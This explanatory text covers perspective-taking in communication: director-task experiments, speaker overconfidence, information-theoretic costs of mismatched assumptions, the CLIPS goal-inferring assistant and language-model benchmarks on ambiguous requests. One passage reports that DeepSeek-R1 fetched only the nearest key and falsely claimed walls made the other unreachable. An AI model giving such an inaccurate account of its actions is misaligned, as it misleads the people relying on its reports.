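Keysar and colleagues had 20 people play the listener with 12 racks. The director was a research assistant who pretended to be another participant and read the critical instructions from a script. For half the racks, the experimenters replaced the misleading object with something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey in place of the smallest candle. They tracked the listeners' eyes to see which objects the listeners considered. In a second experiment, 40 new listeners put the objects into the closed slots themselves, so they almost certainly knew that the director couldn't see those objects.

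| | First experiment: misleading object | First experiment: irrelevant object | Second experiment: misleading object | Second experiment: irrelevant object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the hidden object per trial | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Total time looking at it (seconds) | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Trials in which the listener reached for it | 23% | 0% | 20% | One trial in all |
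| Median time to settle on the right object (seconds) | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

In the first experiment, listeners who reached for the hidden object corrected themselves about a quarter of the time. Otherwise they picked it up and moved it, which happened in 17% of all trials with a misleading object.

Keysar and colleagues concluded that listeners sometimes use an egocentric heuristic, in which they consider whatever fits the words from their own viewpoint and use common ground to correct the result. This takes little effort, and in conversation the speaker can usually correct a mistake. Listeners did take some account of the director's view. In the second experiment, they looked more at the objects both people could see in the five seconds before the critical instruction. Keysar and colleagues acknowledged that their data could not show whether common ground makes listeners less likely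 to consider an object hidden from the director or only helps them correct themselves afterwards.

The 23% shows that listeners can know what a speaker can't see and still fail to use that knowledge. But it is not an estimate of how often people misunderstand ordinary requests, because the experimenters chose each hidden object to match the scripted words.

In *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) made the difference in knowledge even clearer. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. The listener hid an object in a bag, so only he knew what it was. The director then sometimes described a visible object in words that fitted the hidden one better. Listeners often took the director to mean the hidden object, and some tried to move the bag.

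### The dispute over what the task measures

Other researchers found that listeners use common ground much sooner than the egocentric account suggests. *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation* (Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell, 2003) tracked listeners' eyes when an object hidden from the speaker was identical to one both people knew about. The hidden object interfered, but listeners were always more likely to look at the shared one.

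The two results may differ partly because the hidden objects competed with the target in different ways. In the candle display, the hidden candle fits "small" better than the target does, while a hidden object identical to the target fits the words only equally well. A later model by Heller and colleagues, which assumes that listeners use both views at once, shows why this could matter. *The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2018) expresses this as a weighted average, with weight *w* on the speaker's view and 1 − *w* on the listener's own.

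Suppose the speaker asks for "the tape" when both people can see a cassette tape but only the listener can see a roll of sticky tape. The cassette is the only possibility from the speaker's view, but the two are equally likely from the listener's. If the listener gives the speaker's view weight *w* and his own view weight 1 − *w*, he chooses the hidden roll with probability (1 − *w*)/2, which is 25% when the weights are equal. With "the small candle", his own view favours only the hidden candle, so the probability of a mistake is 1 − *w*, or 50% with equal weights. The same listener would therefore look much more egocentric in the candle display.

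Researchers still dispute whether listeners combine both views from the start. Barr et al. (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, note that this idea seems incompatible with some of the evidence.

In *The director task*, Rubio-Fernández (2016) raises a different objection, that the task may measure attention. A listener can perform perfectly by ignoring the closed slots, without thinking about the director. A listener who does look at a hidden object may still be keeping track of what the director knows. The task is also artificial, because people often talk about things they can't currently see, and listeners in the task have to suppress their normal expectation that a speaker may know about such things.

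She tested this with 21 pairs of students, each of whom had a separate screen showing four cells. One cell on the listener's screen was grey, and both students learned that the director's grey cell was always empty. But in some later trials, the director could secretly see the object in the listener's grey cell. If that cell held a blue fish and another held an orange one, the director would ask for "the orange fish". The listener could wonder why the director had mentioned the colour, since "the fish" should have been enough.

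Afterwards, 16 of the 21 listeners said they had suspected that the director could see into the grey cell, and all 16 could give examples. Their eye movements supported this, because they looked at the grey cell less and less during the first half of the game and more again in the second. Four others noticed nothing odd and said they had tried to ignore the cell. The remaining listener noticed the extra detail but thought the director was just being helpful. Being asked directly about this suspicion may have prompted some listeners to agree, but it could not have caused the earlier change in where they looked.

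So a look at a hidden object is poor evidence that a listener has forgotten the speaker's view. This objection applies less to the reaches, because a listener who moves the hidden candle has carried out the instruction wrongly, whether they weren't paying attention or didn't think about the director. None of Rubio-Fernández's listeners clicked on the wrong object, but they had only four cells to watch, which is much easier than watching a rack of 16 slots.

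### Speakers who think they have been clear

Speakers also have trouble keeping the other person's view in mind. Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, had people describe objects to a listener who couldn't see some of the surrounding objects. A circle might be small compared with a larger one that the listener couldn't see, so calling it "small" wouldn't help. Speakers adapted their descriptions to what the listener could see when they had time to plan, but not when they had to start speaking quickly. Horton and Keysar suggested that people first plan a description from their own point of view and then, if they have time, check it against common ground.

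That check would be more reliable if speakers could tell when they had been unclear. In Keysar and Henly's *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), speakers read ambiguous sentences aloud to convey one particular meaning, then judged whether the listener had understood it. One sentence was "Angela shot the man with the gun", in which either Angela or the man could have the gun. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, reports that 40 pairs took part and that the experimenters warned speakers about the ambiguity. Speakers still overestimated how often their intonation had made the meaning clear. Listeners misunderstood 39% of the time, and were as confident when wrong as when right.

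Schonwald also reports that speakers were misunderstood in 46% of the cases in which they thought they had succeeded, and wrongly thought they had failed in only 12%. These figures are inconsistent with an overall failure rate of 39%. They would be consistent if speakers failed to notice 46% of the misunderstandings and mistook 12% of their successes for failures. Speakers would then have expected to be understood about 72% of the time (0.46 × 39% + 0.88 × 61%), but were actually understood 61% of the time.

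In a second experiment, other people learned what the speaker meant before listening to the recordings, unlike the overhearers in the tangram games. They did not systematically overestimate how well the speaker had conveyed the meaning, so knowing it doesn't seem to be enough to cause the overconfidence. Keysar suggested that the mental effort of speaking makes it harder to notice what others will find difficult. If so, a person who wants to know whether their instruction is clear might do better to ask a colleague who knows the aim than to rely on their own impression.

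The speakers read sentences that someone else had written, and people might avoid such ambiguities in their own speech. According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, Keysar and Henly recognised this limitation but thought it highly unlikely that speakers do avoid them.

A study of hospital shift changes suggests that the problem also occurs when people choose their own words. In the study, described on the University of Chicago's *All research* page, departing interns briefed the doctors taking over their patients. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern did not realise which information the departing intern considered most important. Both groups still thought the briefings had gone well. The page also reports that people overestimate their clarity even more with close friends. So the shared history that lets tangram partners use shorter descriptions may also lead speakers to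 leave out too much.

### The cost of a wrong assumption in bits

The log₂ rule from the first section shows how much information an instruction lacks when the speaker misjudges the listener. Suppose the office manager thinks the assistant gives her intended task a probability of 1/2, so she supplies log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the assistant gives it a probability of only 1/16, the instruction needs log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so 3 are missing. With 16 equally likely tasks, her one bit leaves eight candidates, and the assistant has a one in eight chance of guessing the right one.

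In general,

missing bits = log₂(P(t) / Q(t)),

where P(t) is the probability that the speaker thinks the listener gives task *t*, and Q(t) is the probability the listener really gives it. A negative result means that she has supplied more than the listener needed. If she had made the opposite mistake, assuming 1/16 when the true probability was 1/2, she would have supplied three surplus bits.

Earlier, the manager asked for one of the eight tasks half the time and for each of the other seven 1/14 of the time. Her regular assistant knew this. Now she instructs a new assistant as if he knew it too, but he considers all eight tasks equally likely.

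| What she wants | Probability she assumes | His actual probability | Bits she supplies | Bits he needs | Missing bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual task | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| One particular other task | 1/14 | 1/8 | 3.8 | 3 | −0.8 |

She wants the usual task half the time and one of the others the rest of the time, so the average shortage is 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.6 bits. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

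D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) × log₂(P(t) / Q(t)).

To calculate the divergence, we multiply the number of missing bits for each task by how often the speaker wants that task, then add up the results. This gives the average extra information the instructions need because the listener expects Q instead of P. The formula assumes that P is also how often the speaker actually wants each task. The divergence is zero if P and Q are the same and positive otherwise, so a wrong assumption always increases the information needed on average.

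The average understates the problem, because extra words in one instruction can't make up for missing words in another. The manager is most likely to be misunderstood on the task she has requested most often. She explains her unusual requests more fully than she needs to, but her usual request leaves the new assistant with four possible tasks, and he guesses wrong three times out of four.

If the listener has never thought of a task, he gives it a probability of zero, and the divergence is infinite. Rewording the request won't help him choose that task, so the speaker first has to tell him that it exists.

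The calculation also assumes that both people interpret the words in the same way, but in the candle example they don't. "The small candle" gives the listener enough bits to single out one of his three candles, but from his side it's the wrong one, the candle hidden from the director. If the director said "the smallest candle" to be clearer, the hidden candle would seem an even better choice.

### How speaker and listener can share the work

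Keysar's directors had to read from a script. Hawkins and colleagues asked what speakers say when they can choose their own words and know that some objects are hidden from them.

In the first experiment, 83 pairs played an online game with a grid of nine cells. Each object had one of four shapes, one of four colours and one of four textures. The speaker typed a description of the target for the listener to click on, and in half of the trials curtains covered two cells on the speaker's screen. When the target was the only visible object of its shape, such as the only star, speakers used an average of 1.25 more words if there were curtains, mostly to mention the texture and sometimes the colour. Without curtains, they added only 0.56 words when another visible object had the target's shape.

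Of the 63 objects other than the target, 15 have the same shape. If a hidden object is equally likely to be any of the 63, it has about a 24% chance of also fitting "the star". Adding the colour reduces this chance to 3 in 63, or about 5%, and adding the texture as well reduces it to zero.

The extra words are unnecessary if the listener ignores hidden objects, so their value also depends on how much the speaker trusts the listener to do this. The table shows how much the colour word helps when the hidden object is a star of another colour, which happens 12 times in 63. It uses the weighted average from the dispute over the director task.

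| Weight the listener gives the speaker's view | Chance that "the star" leads to the target | Bits gained by adding the colour | Average gain over all possible hidden objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.19 |
| 1/2 | 75% | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

For a given listener, the average gain from the longer description is proportional to the chance that a hidden object fits the short description but not the longer one. A speaker should therefore say more when she is less sure what the listener sees, unless she is confident that the listener will allow for her ignorance. The possibility of hidden objects strengthens the case for a more specific description when both descriptions already single out the target among the visible objects. Hawkins and colleagues present a proof that it always does, but this can fail in other scenes, because the hidden object may fit the longer description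 too.

The extra words were unnecessary in this experiment. The hidden objects never had the target's shape, and listeners chose wrongly in only 2.5% of trials, with no significant difference between conditions. The speakers couldn't have known this, so their caution was reasonable.

For the second experiment, Hawkins and colleagues used the objects from the 2003 study by Keysar, Lin and Barr. In some of the 116 pairs, the speaker had to send the original scripted wording on critical trials, while in the others the speaker could write anything except a purely spatial description. Listeners moved the hidden object in 51% of critical trials with the script and 20% without it. The scripted rate was slightly higher than in 2003. Where the script had "the tape", an unscripted speaker might write "the clear audio cassette tape", even though they could see only one object that could be called tape.

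Separate judges rated how well each description fitted the target and the hidden object. The scripted phrases fitted the hidden object at least as well as the target, while the speakers' own phrases fitted the target much better. The better a phrase fitted the target relative to the hidden object, the fewer mistakes listeners made (a correlation of −0.81). Listeners in Keysar's experiments may therefore have made many of their mistakes because they expected a cooperative speaker to be more specific. However, speakers in the scripted group could write their own descriptions in some of the other trials, and these were often very precise. This may have led listeners to expect precision and made the vague scripted phrases more misleading.

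Extra detail still failed in a fifth of the unscripted trials. Three of the eight sets of objects accounted for most of these errors. The worst set included two brushes so alike that almost any additional detail fitted both. A speaker who knows that something is hidden from her can add detail, but she can't tell which details will rule out the hidden object.

Hawkins and colleagues explain these results as a division of effort. Considering the other person's view improves accuracy but takes mental work, so each person should do less of it when they expect the other to do more. In one simulation, the best compromise was for the speaker to give the listener's view a weight of 0.33 and the listener to give the speaker's view 0.55. These weights depend on the assumed penalty for effort. Speakers in the first experiment behaved as if they gave the listener's view a weight close to 1, perhaps because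 the simple shapes made it easy to imagine what might be hidden.

The theory also predicts that listeners will try harder once they learn that a speaker is being vague. Errors fell from 43% in the first critical trial to 30% in the fourth. But players found out about each mistake and had to try again, so they may instead have learned that the game contained traps. In an easier version with the simple shapes, a program deliberately gave ambiguous descriptions such as "the square", and listeners made no more mistakes in the critical trials than in the others.

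A listener can help by ruling out what the speaker can't know about. If the assistant made a new draft this morning without telling the manager, she can't mean that one when she asks him to send "the draft". But a general instruction such as "Delete every backup more than 30 days old" may cover backups she has forgotten or never knew existed. The assistant can't assume that she wants to spare them, or that she would still want them deleted if she knew what they contained. An AI agent faces the same problem when it finds files the user has never seen.

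The person with the extra information can also share it. *Let's you do that*, by Bard, Anderson and colleagues, compares several accounts of who is responsible for information that only one person has. One account, based on Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's idea that partners minimise their combined effort, requires each person to report what only they know. In the candle game, the listener could say, "There's a smaller one on my side. Do you mean the medium one?" The director would have found it much harder to prevent the mistake, because he could not know that the hidden object was a candle.

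## The doors-and-keys assistant: inferring a goal from an ambiguous request

In the hidden-object experiments, listeners had to work out which object a speaker meant. When someone asks for help, the listener can also consider what she is trying to do. A person who asks for "the red key" while walking towards a locked door probably wants the key for that door, so the listener may learn more from where she is walking than from what she says.

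Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant that uses both kinds of evidence. They tested the assistant, CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), mainly in a computer game called Doors, Keys & Gems. The player wants one of four coloured gems, many of which are behind locked doors. A key opens only doors of its own colour and disappears after one use. The assistant can fetch keys and open doors but can't pick up gems, and nobody tells it which gem the player wants.

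### Working back from a request to a goal

CLIPS contains a model of how a person with a given goal would act and speak. The model has four steps:

1. The player wants one of the gems on a fixed list. The prior is equal, so each of the four gems starts with a probability of 1/4.
2. She makes a joint plan, which covers what the assistant will do as well as what she will do.
3. She acts on the plan, though not perfectly. The chance that she takes a particular action is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost is what it would take to reach the gem after starting with that action. A high β means that she nearly always takes the cheapest route, much as a high α means that an RSA speaker nearly always picks the best word.
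4. She may describe part of the plan aloud. The program lists the steps worth mentioning, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door, and picks up to three at random. A language model then estimates how likely a person would be to express those steps in the words she used.

CLIPS runs this model for every gem and compares the results with what the player did and said:

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal)

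The assistant doesn't count its own actions as evidence of the player's goal. Otherwise, if it had stood still so far, it could take that as a sign that the player wants a gem she can reach without help.

The player in this model is simpler than Frank and Goodman's speaker, who prefers the word that best singles out her target. The player just mentions a few things she has planned. Her request is informative because different gems require different plans.

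### Three red keys and one request

In one problem, the player asks for a red key when there are three. CLIPS infers that she wants the yellow gem and fetches the red key she needs to reach it. A literal listener might bring one of the other two.

A made-up example shows how the update works. Suppose the yellow, red and blue gems each require a different red key, and the green gem requires none. The player asks for "the red key" and walks in a direction that fits either the yellow gem or the green one.

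| Gem | Prior | Chance of the request | Chance of the walk | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| Red | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0075 | 0.1 |
| Blue | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0075 | 0.1 |
| Green | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The request alone would give the yellow gem a probability of 1/3, since it fits three gems equally well. The walk alone would give it 0.44. Together they give it 0.8, because the request rules out the green gem and the walk makes the other two less likely. Singling out one of four equally likely gems takes 2 bits. The request supplies about 0.42 bits and the walk adds another 1.26, so most of the information comes from the player's movement rather than their words.

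*Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) describes an earlier program that interpreted route directions by considering what else the speaker could have said. In the paper's example, "walk along the blue carpet and you pass two objects" fits both a long route that ends at a sofa and a shorter one. But someone describing the long route would probably have said "go to the sofa", so the shorter one is more likely. The program used a listener model to propose up to 40 sequences of actions and a speaker model to estimate how likely a person would be to give that instruction for each one, then combined the two models' scores. This raised accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points on routes through virtual corridors, and by 0 to 2.3 points on three other sets of tasks, such as mixing coloured liquids. The gains on routes were largest when the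 directions were several sentences long, because one early misreading can make all the later steps wrong.

### Asking for one key when two are needed

A request can also leave out part of what the speaker needs. In another CLIPS problem, the player asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem. CLIPS brings both, while a literal listener brings only one.

CLIPS can do this because it models the player as mentioning only part of her plan. It treats her request as a sample from a longer list and infers the rest from the locked doors. If it treated what she left unsaid as evidence, as Frank and Goodman's pragmatic listener does, it might infer from a request for one key that she wanted only one.

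The household problems, set in the VirtualHome simulator, include a similar case. The human puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to infer that she wants three of each. The possible goals included setting the table for one to four people, so stating the number would have supplied up to 2 bits of information, but the plates already suggest it.

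Filling in the unstated part of a request like this is fairly safe in the game, where fetching a spare key wastes only a few steps. An assistant would take a greater risk if it heard "Delete the laptop backups" and decided that the office manager's plan must include the server backups too.

### Acting before the goal is certain

CLIPS can help without first settling on one goal. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the action's average cost across the possible goals, weighted by the probability of each goal.

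This matters in a problem where the player asks the assistant to unlock a red door and both the second and third doors are red. The player more likely wants the blue gem, and the second door is the quickest way to it, but opening that door would put the green gem out of reach. The third door leads to both. Suppose that the blue gem has a probability of 2/3 and the green gem 1/3, that the second door costs 10 if she wants the blue gem and 100 if she wants the green one, and that the third door costs 12 either way. The expected cost is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 100 = 40 for the second door and 12 for the third, so CLIPS picks the third. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried an alternative rule, which picks a goal at random according to its probability and acts on it, the assistant opened the second door 66% of the time.

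In another problem, the player asks for a yellow key. Her goal could be any of three gems, but all three require the same key. If the gems are equally likely, the assistant still lacks about 1.58 bits of information about the goal, but it knows enough to take the next step.

The rule can also favour caution. If the manager's assistant is 80% sure that she wants the old backups deleted at once, but an unwanted deletion would be 50 times as bad as an unnecessary wait for approval, it should list the files first. This works only if the assistant has a realistic idea of how bad each mistake would be.

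### How well CLIPS did

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for the game and 25 for the household. They showed the game problems to 100 people in the United States, who each judged 15 by marking all the gems the player might want and the keys or doors the assistant should deal with. The table gives the results for the game. Precision is the share of the keys and doors the assistant chose that were right, and recall is the share of the right ones that it chose.

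| Listener | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, words and actions | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| CLIPS, words alone | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS, actions alone | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Literal listener, easiest way to obey | none | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Literal listener, random way to obey | none | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Guessing among four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so the player's first few steps alone revealed little about the goal. No listener could reach 1, because in some problems the evidence fits several gems. The order was the same in the household problems, with 0.63 for words and actions, 0.37 for words alone and 0.25 for actions alone. In those problems, the literal listener had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.70, compared with 0.87 and 1.00 for CLIPS.

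The literal listener uses neither the player's movements nor her reasons for speaking, and either omission could explain its low scores. The words-only version of CLIPS also ignores movements but did far better in the game, so most of the improvement seems to come from inferring what plan would lead someone to make the request. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers simplified some requests for the literal listener. For example, they shortened "I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue key?" to "Can you get the blue key?", which removed a clue about the player's plan.

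An assistant can partly make up for not using the player's words by watching the player for longer. The scores above come from assistants that stopped updating their probabilities once the player had spoken. When the actions-only version kept watching while it helped, its precision rose from 0.43 to 0.88 and its recall from 0.40 to 0.90. But reaching the gem took about 15% longer than with CLIPS, which could use the request from the start.

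*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, shows that an instruction can help a listener identify the goal sooner. The listener was an outside observer who watched a player and a robot work together. Before either had moved, hearing the instruction raised the model's probability for the true goal from 0.25 to 0.64, and people's from 0.23 to 0.51. By the end, the model was nearly certain of the goal with the instruction (0.99) or without it (0.98).

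These are strong results for a small game, but the model's designers also wrote the requests, and the player CLIPS assisted was a program that mostly followed a good plan. The test doesn't show how well CLIPS would handle real players' requests and detours.

### Language models on similar problems

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, by giving it a picture of the game and the same rules people received. It gave the true goal a probability of only 0.29, with a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.37. It often misread the picture, inventing labels or overlooking which gems were behind which doors. The researchers suspected it would do better with a written description of the layout.

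In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) gave models the layout as text. They adapted the grids from the CLIPS study to make 20 problems and compared three models with 52 students. One of the two prompts for the models contained two explained problems, much like the students' instructions. The other had seven worked examples of the reasoning and some additional rules. The table shows how often the models and students identified the player's goal.

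| Listener | Two explained problems | Seven worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |
| Students | 80% | not tested |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 matched the students only with help that the students didn't get. With 20 problems, the gap between 80% and 85% is one problem. DeepSeek-R1 failed on a request much like the one for a single red key in the CLIPS study. The player asked for "a red key for this door" when two red doors blocked the way. The model fetched only the nearest key, and its output included the false claim that walls made the other one unreachable.

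Newer models still have trouble when there are more possibilities. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, two smaller versions of it and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on 400 household episodes from the HandMeThat v2 benchmark. Each episode describes in text what a person has been doing and then gives a request to a robot, such as "hand me the dusty one". The robot has one attempt to find the right object.

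GPT-5 succeeded 81% to 83% of the time when the request was unambiguous, but only 18% of the time when it had to infer the goal from the person's earlier actions. On the two hardest levels, it succeeded 7% to 8% of the time. Even an ideal listener would miss some of the very hardest requests, because they can't be fully resolved without knowing the person's preferences.

The 18% is more informative because the text included the person's earlier actions. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues tried a prompt that had the model infer the goal before planning its actions, and another method that added generated stories and pictures of each step. Neither did significantly better than the other with any of the four models. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and later models may score higher, but its results suggest that a listener can have the necessary context and still fail to use it.

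### "Take this one" and "red ones are good"

A request for a key applies to one occasion, so if the player will need help again, she might do better to explain what she values. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares these two kinds of guidance. An instruction names an action to take, while a description gives general information about what is good or bad.

In one game, a tourist picks mushrooms, which come in three colours and three textures. Green is worth 2 points, red 0 and blue −2. Spots are worth 1 point, a plain surface 0 and stripes −1. A guide knows these values and can send the tourist one message. The tourist then picks one mushroom from the patch in front of them, which holds three of the nine kinds, and may go on to other patches that the guide can't see.

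Suppose the first patch holds a spotted red mushroom, a plain red one and a striped blue one. The table gives the average points for a tourist who takes the message literally and picks at random whenever it doesn't settle the choice.

| Message | This patch | Each later patch |
|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1 | 0.25 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.67 | 1.29 |

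The instruction gets the tourist the best mushroom in this patch. It helps little in later patches, because only a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom, and a tourist who takes the instruction literally has no guidance in the others. "Green is worth 2" is useless in this patch, which has nothing green, but about three-quarters of all patches contain something green. Of these three messages, the instruction is best if the tourist visits only this patch, the warning about blue is best if the tourist visits one to three more, and the message about green is best if the tourist visits at least four more.

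People made a similar switch. Sumers and colleagues analysed 2,772 messages from 99 participants who played the guide. The participants favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting two or four.

The researchers then compared a literal listener with a pragmatic one that infers the guide's values from which message the guide chose. The pragmatic listener also estimates how far ahead the guide was thinking, since an instruction suggests that the guide was concerned with the present patch. Given the participants' messages, the pragmatic listener earned an average of 0.94 points in later patches, compared with 0.79 for the literal listener.

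All of this gain came from instructions, for which pragmatic inference added an average of 0.42 points. A listener who hears "Take the spotted red one" and sees which mushrooms the guide passed over can infer that spots are probably good, or that stripes or blue are bad, and use this in patches without that mushroom. A description already gives information that applies to other patches, so the listener has less to infer.

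For descriptions, pragmatic inference lowered scores by an average of 0.07 points. The model assumes that guides say whatever will earn the tourist the most, even if they have to exaggerate, for example by saying that spots are worth 2 points when they are worth 1. It therefore gives some weight to values other than the stated one. But the participants almost always told the truth, so this assumption was wrong, and the literal listener did better by believing them.

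If the office manager wants only one file removed, "Delete the backup from March" is enough. "I never need a backup once it is 30 days old" takes no more effort to say and also guides the assistant next month, but it makes today's task less clear. An assistant that hears only the first instruction could guess the general rule, but it would risk being wrong if March was a special case.

### Where goal inference breaks down

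CLIPS divides all the probability among the goals on its list, even if the player wants something else. The list had four goals in the game and six to 12 in the household. An assistant whose list contains only ways of deleting old backups could become very confident in one of them even when the manager wants the files moved to another drive.

A longer list soon requires a lot of computation, because CLIPS works through every goal and every request that each plan might produce. A plan with 50 steps worth mentioning gives 20,875 ways of mentioning one, two or three of them, before the program discards the less likely ones. The number of goals can also grow quickly. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a game in which someone spells a word with lettered blocks, where nine to 11 blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words.

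That paper suggests that people first think of a few plausible goals and then check them against the evidence, rather than considering every possibility. Someone who sees a person boil a kettle may think of tea at once. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) has a language model add goals to a list of candidates during a conversation and remove those that seem unlikely, undesirable or unsafe. Both approaches avoid a fixed list, but neither can identify the right goal if it is never proposed.

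CLIPS also assumes that the player plans fairly well. Considering different values of β allows for some mistakes, but a player who takes an odd route can still mislead it. In the one game problem where its inference failed, the player's actions were inefficient for her true goal, and the assistant confidently did the wrong thing. Ying and colleagues found that their earlier model could go wrong when a player stood still for a few extra turns. They add that real speakers may forget to mention an important step or describe a plan that isn't the best one.

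The assistant can't ask which gem the player wants, either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose adding questions by having it plan ahead for actions that would reveal her goal. Without questions, it can hedge against uncertainty only when some available action, like opening the third door, suits all the likely goals.

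## Describing an image in words: a lower bound on what must be said

The player in the gem game had four possible goals, so 2 bits were enough to identify one. A person who asks an image generator for a picture is choosing from far more possibilities. Wagner and colleagues use this case to work out the least information a request must convey. They also argue that beyond a certain level of detail, describing a picture takes more information than specifying it directly.

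They were arguing against the prediction that plain language will replace programming languages. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said in 2025 that the new programming language is called "human". They use "formal language" to mean one with fixed rules and no ambiguity, such as pixel values for an image, code for a program or notation for music.

### What the words must convey

A request has explicit constraints, which the user states, and implicit ones, which she expects the generator to meet anyway. If she asks for "a Dalmatian on grass", the breed and the background are explicit constraints, and the dog having four legs is an implicit one. An image is acceptable if it meets all the constraints.

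Wagner and colleagues use mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another, to measure how closely the output must match what the user has in mind. Suppose a user is imagining one of eight equally likely pictures, each of which shows a cat or a dog, indoors or outdoors, as a photograph or a drawing. If the generator always gets the animal right and picks the rest at random, its output narrows the eight possibilities to four, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If it always produces the exact picture, the mutual information is 3 bits. If it gets the animal right only 90% of the time and picks the rest at random, the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

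Task specificity (σ) is the lowest mutual information at which the output is acceptable as often as the user requires. If she cares only about the animal, σ is 1 bit when she tolerates no errors and 0.53 bits when she tolerates one in ten. It is zero if she would accept anything, and 3 bits if she would accept only the exact picture she envisions. Those 3 bits are the entropy of the envisioned picture, H(Y), which is the average number of bits needed to identify it.

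In the model, information passes along a chain:

envisioned picture (Y) → task (T) → words (U) → output (Ŷ)

A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that no step in such a chain can restore information that an earlier step lost. Writing I for mutual information, this gives

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; U).

An acceptable output must carry at least σ bits about the envisioned picture, so the words must carry at least σ bits too.

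### The translation gap and the crossover

Everyday language has to serve every topic, so it doesn't fit any single topic perfectly. Suppose a sea chart uses four symbols equally often: a house, a tree, an anchor and a buoy. A notation designed for the chart could give each symbol a 2-bit code. Everyday language tends to have shorter expressions for things people mention more, so it might take 1 bit for the house, 2 for the tree and 3 each for the anchor and the buoy, an average of 2.25 bits per symbol.

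The extra 0.25 bits are the translation gap, Δ. This is another Kullback-Leibler divergence, between how often people want each output and how often everyday language would lead one to expect it. Wagner and colleagues give the example of bananas, which are usually yellow in pictures. People seldom write "yellow banana" because readers assume the colour.

They add the gap to the task specificity to get a lower bound on the length of a description in words:

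L(words) ≥ σ + Δ.

A formal specification, in their model, always describes the envisioned output completely. Its average length is therefore H(Y) + R, where R is the redundancy of the formal language, meaning the bits it uses beyond the minimum. The crossover theorem follows in three steps:

1. Words take at least σ + Δ bits, and a formal specification takes H(Y) + R.
2. Words can therefore be shorter only if σ + Δ < H(Y) + R.
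3. Subtracting Δ from both sides gives σ < σ\*, where σ\* = H(Y) + R − Δ.

Suppose H(Y) is 1,000 bits, R is 50 and Δ is 200, which puts the threshold σ\* at 850 bits. A task with a specificity of 900 bits takes at least 1,100 bits to describe in words, compared with 1,050 in the formal language. A task with a specificity of 300 bits takes at least 500 bits in words. Real sentences may exceed these minimums, so below the threshold the theorem shows only that words may be shorter than the formal language.

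### A novel for a small picture

Wagner and colleagues illustrate the limit with a colour image of 250 by 250 pixels. Each pixel has red, green and blue values, so the image has 187,500 values. Each value has 256 possible levels and takes 8 bits, so the whole image takes 1.5 million bits. A character from an alphabet of 32 carries at most log₂ 32 = 5 bits, so picking out one image from all possible images takes 300,000 characters, about as many as a novel.

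A description in ordinary English would need far more characters, because five bits per character is possible only if every string of letters, including gibberish, is a usable message. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) estimates the information in English from how well language models predict it, and its result is consistent with Shannon's estimate of about 1 bit per character. At that rate, the description would need 1.5 million characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that the information per character keeps falling over about the first 10,000 characters of a text, so a very long description would be even less efficient.

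Nobody writes such prompts, partly because nearly all of those possible images are meaningless noise. Photographs have regularities that make them easier to describe. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) reports that the language model Chinchilla 70B could compress small pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size without losing any detail. At that rate, the 250 by 250 image would still take about 650,000 bits. Most of the saving must therefore come from users accepting many different images and from the listener already knowing a great deal about what things look like.

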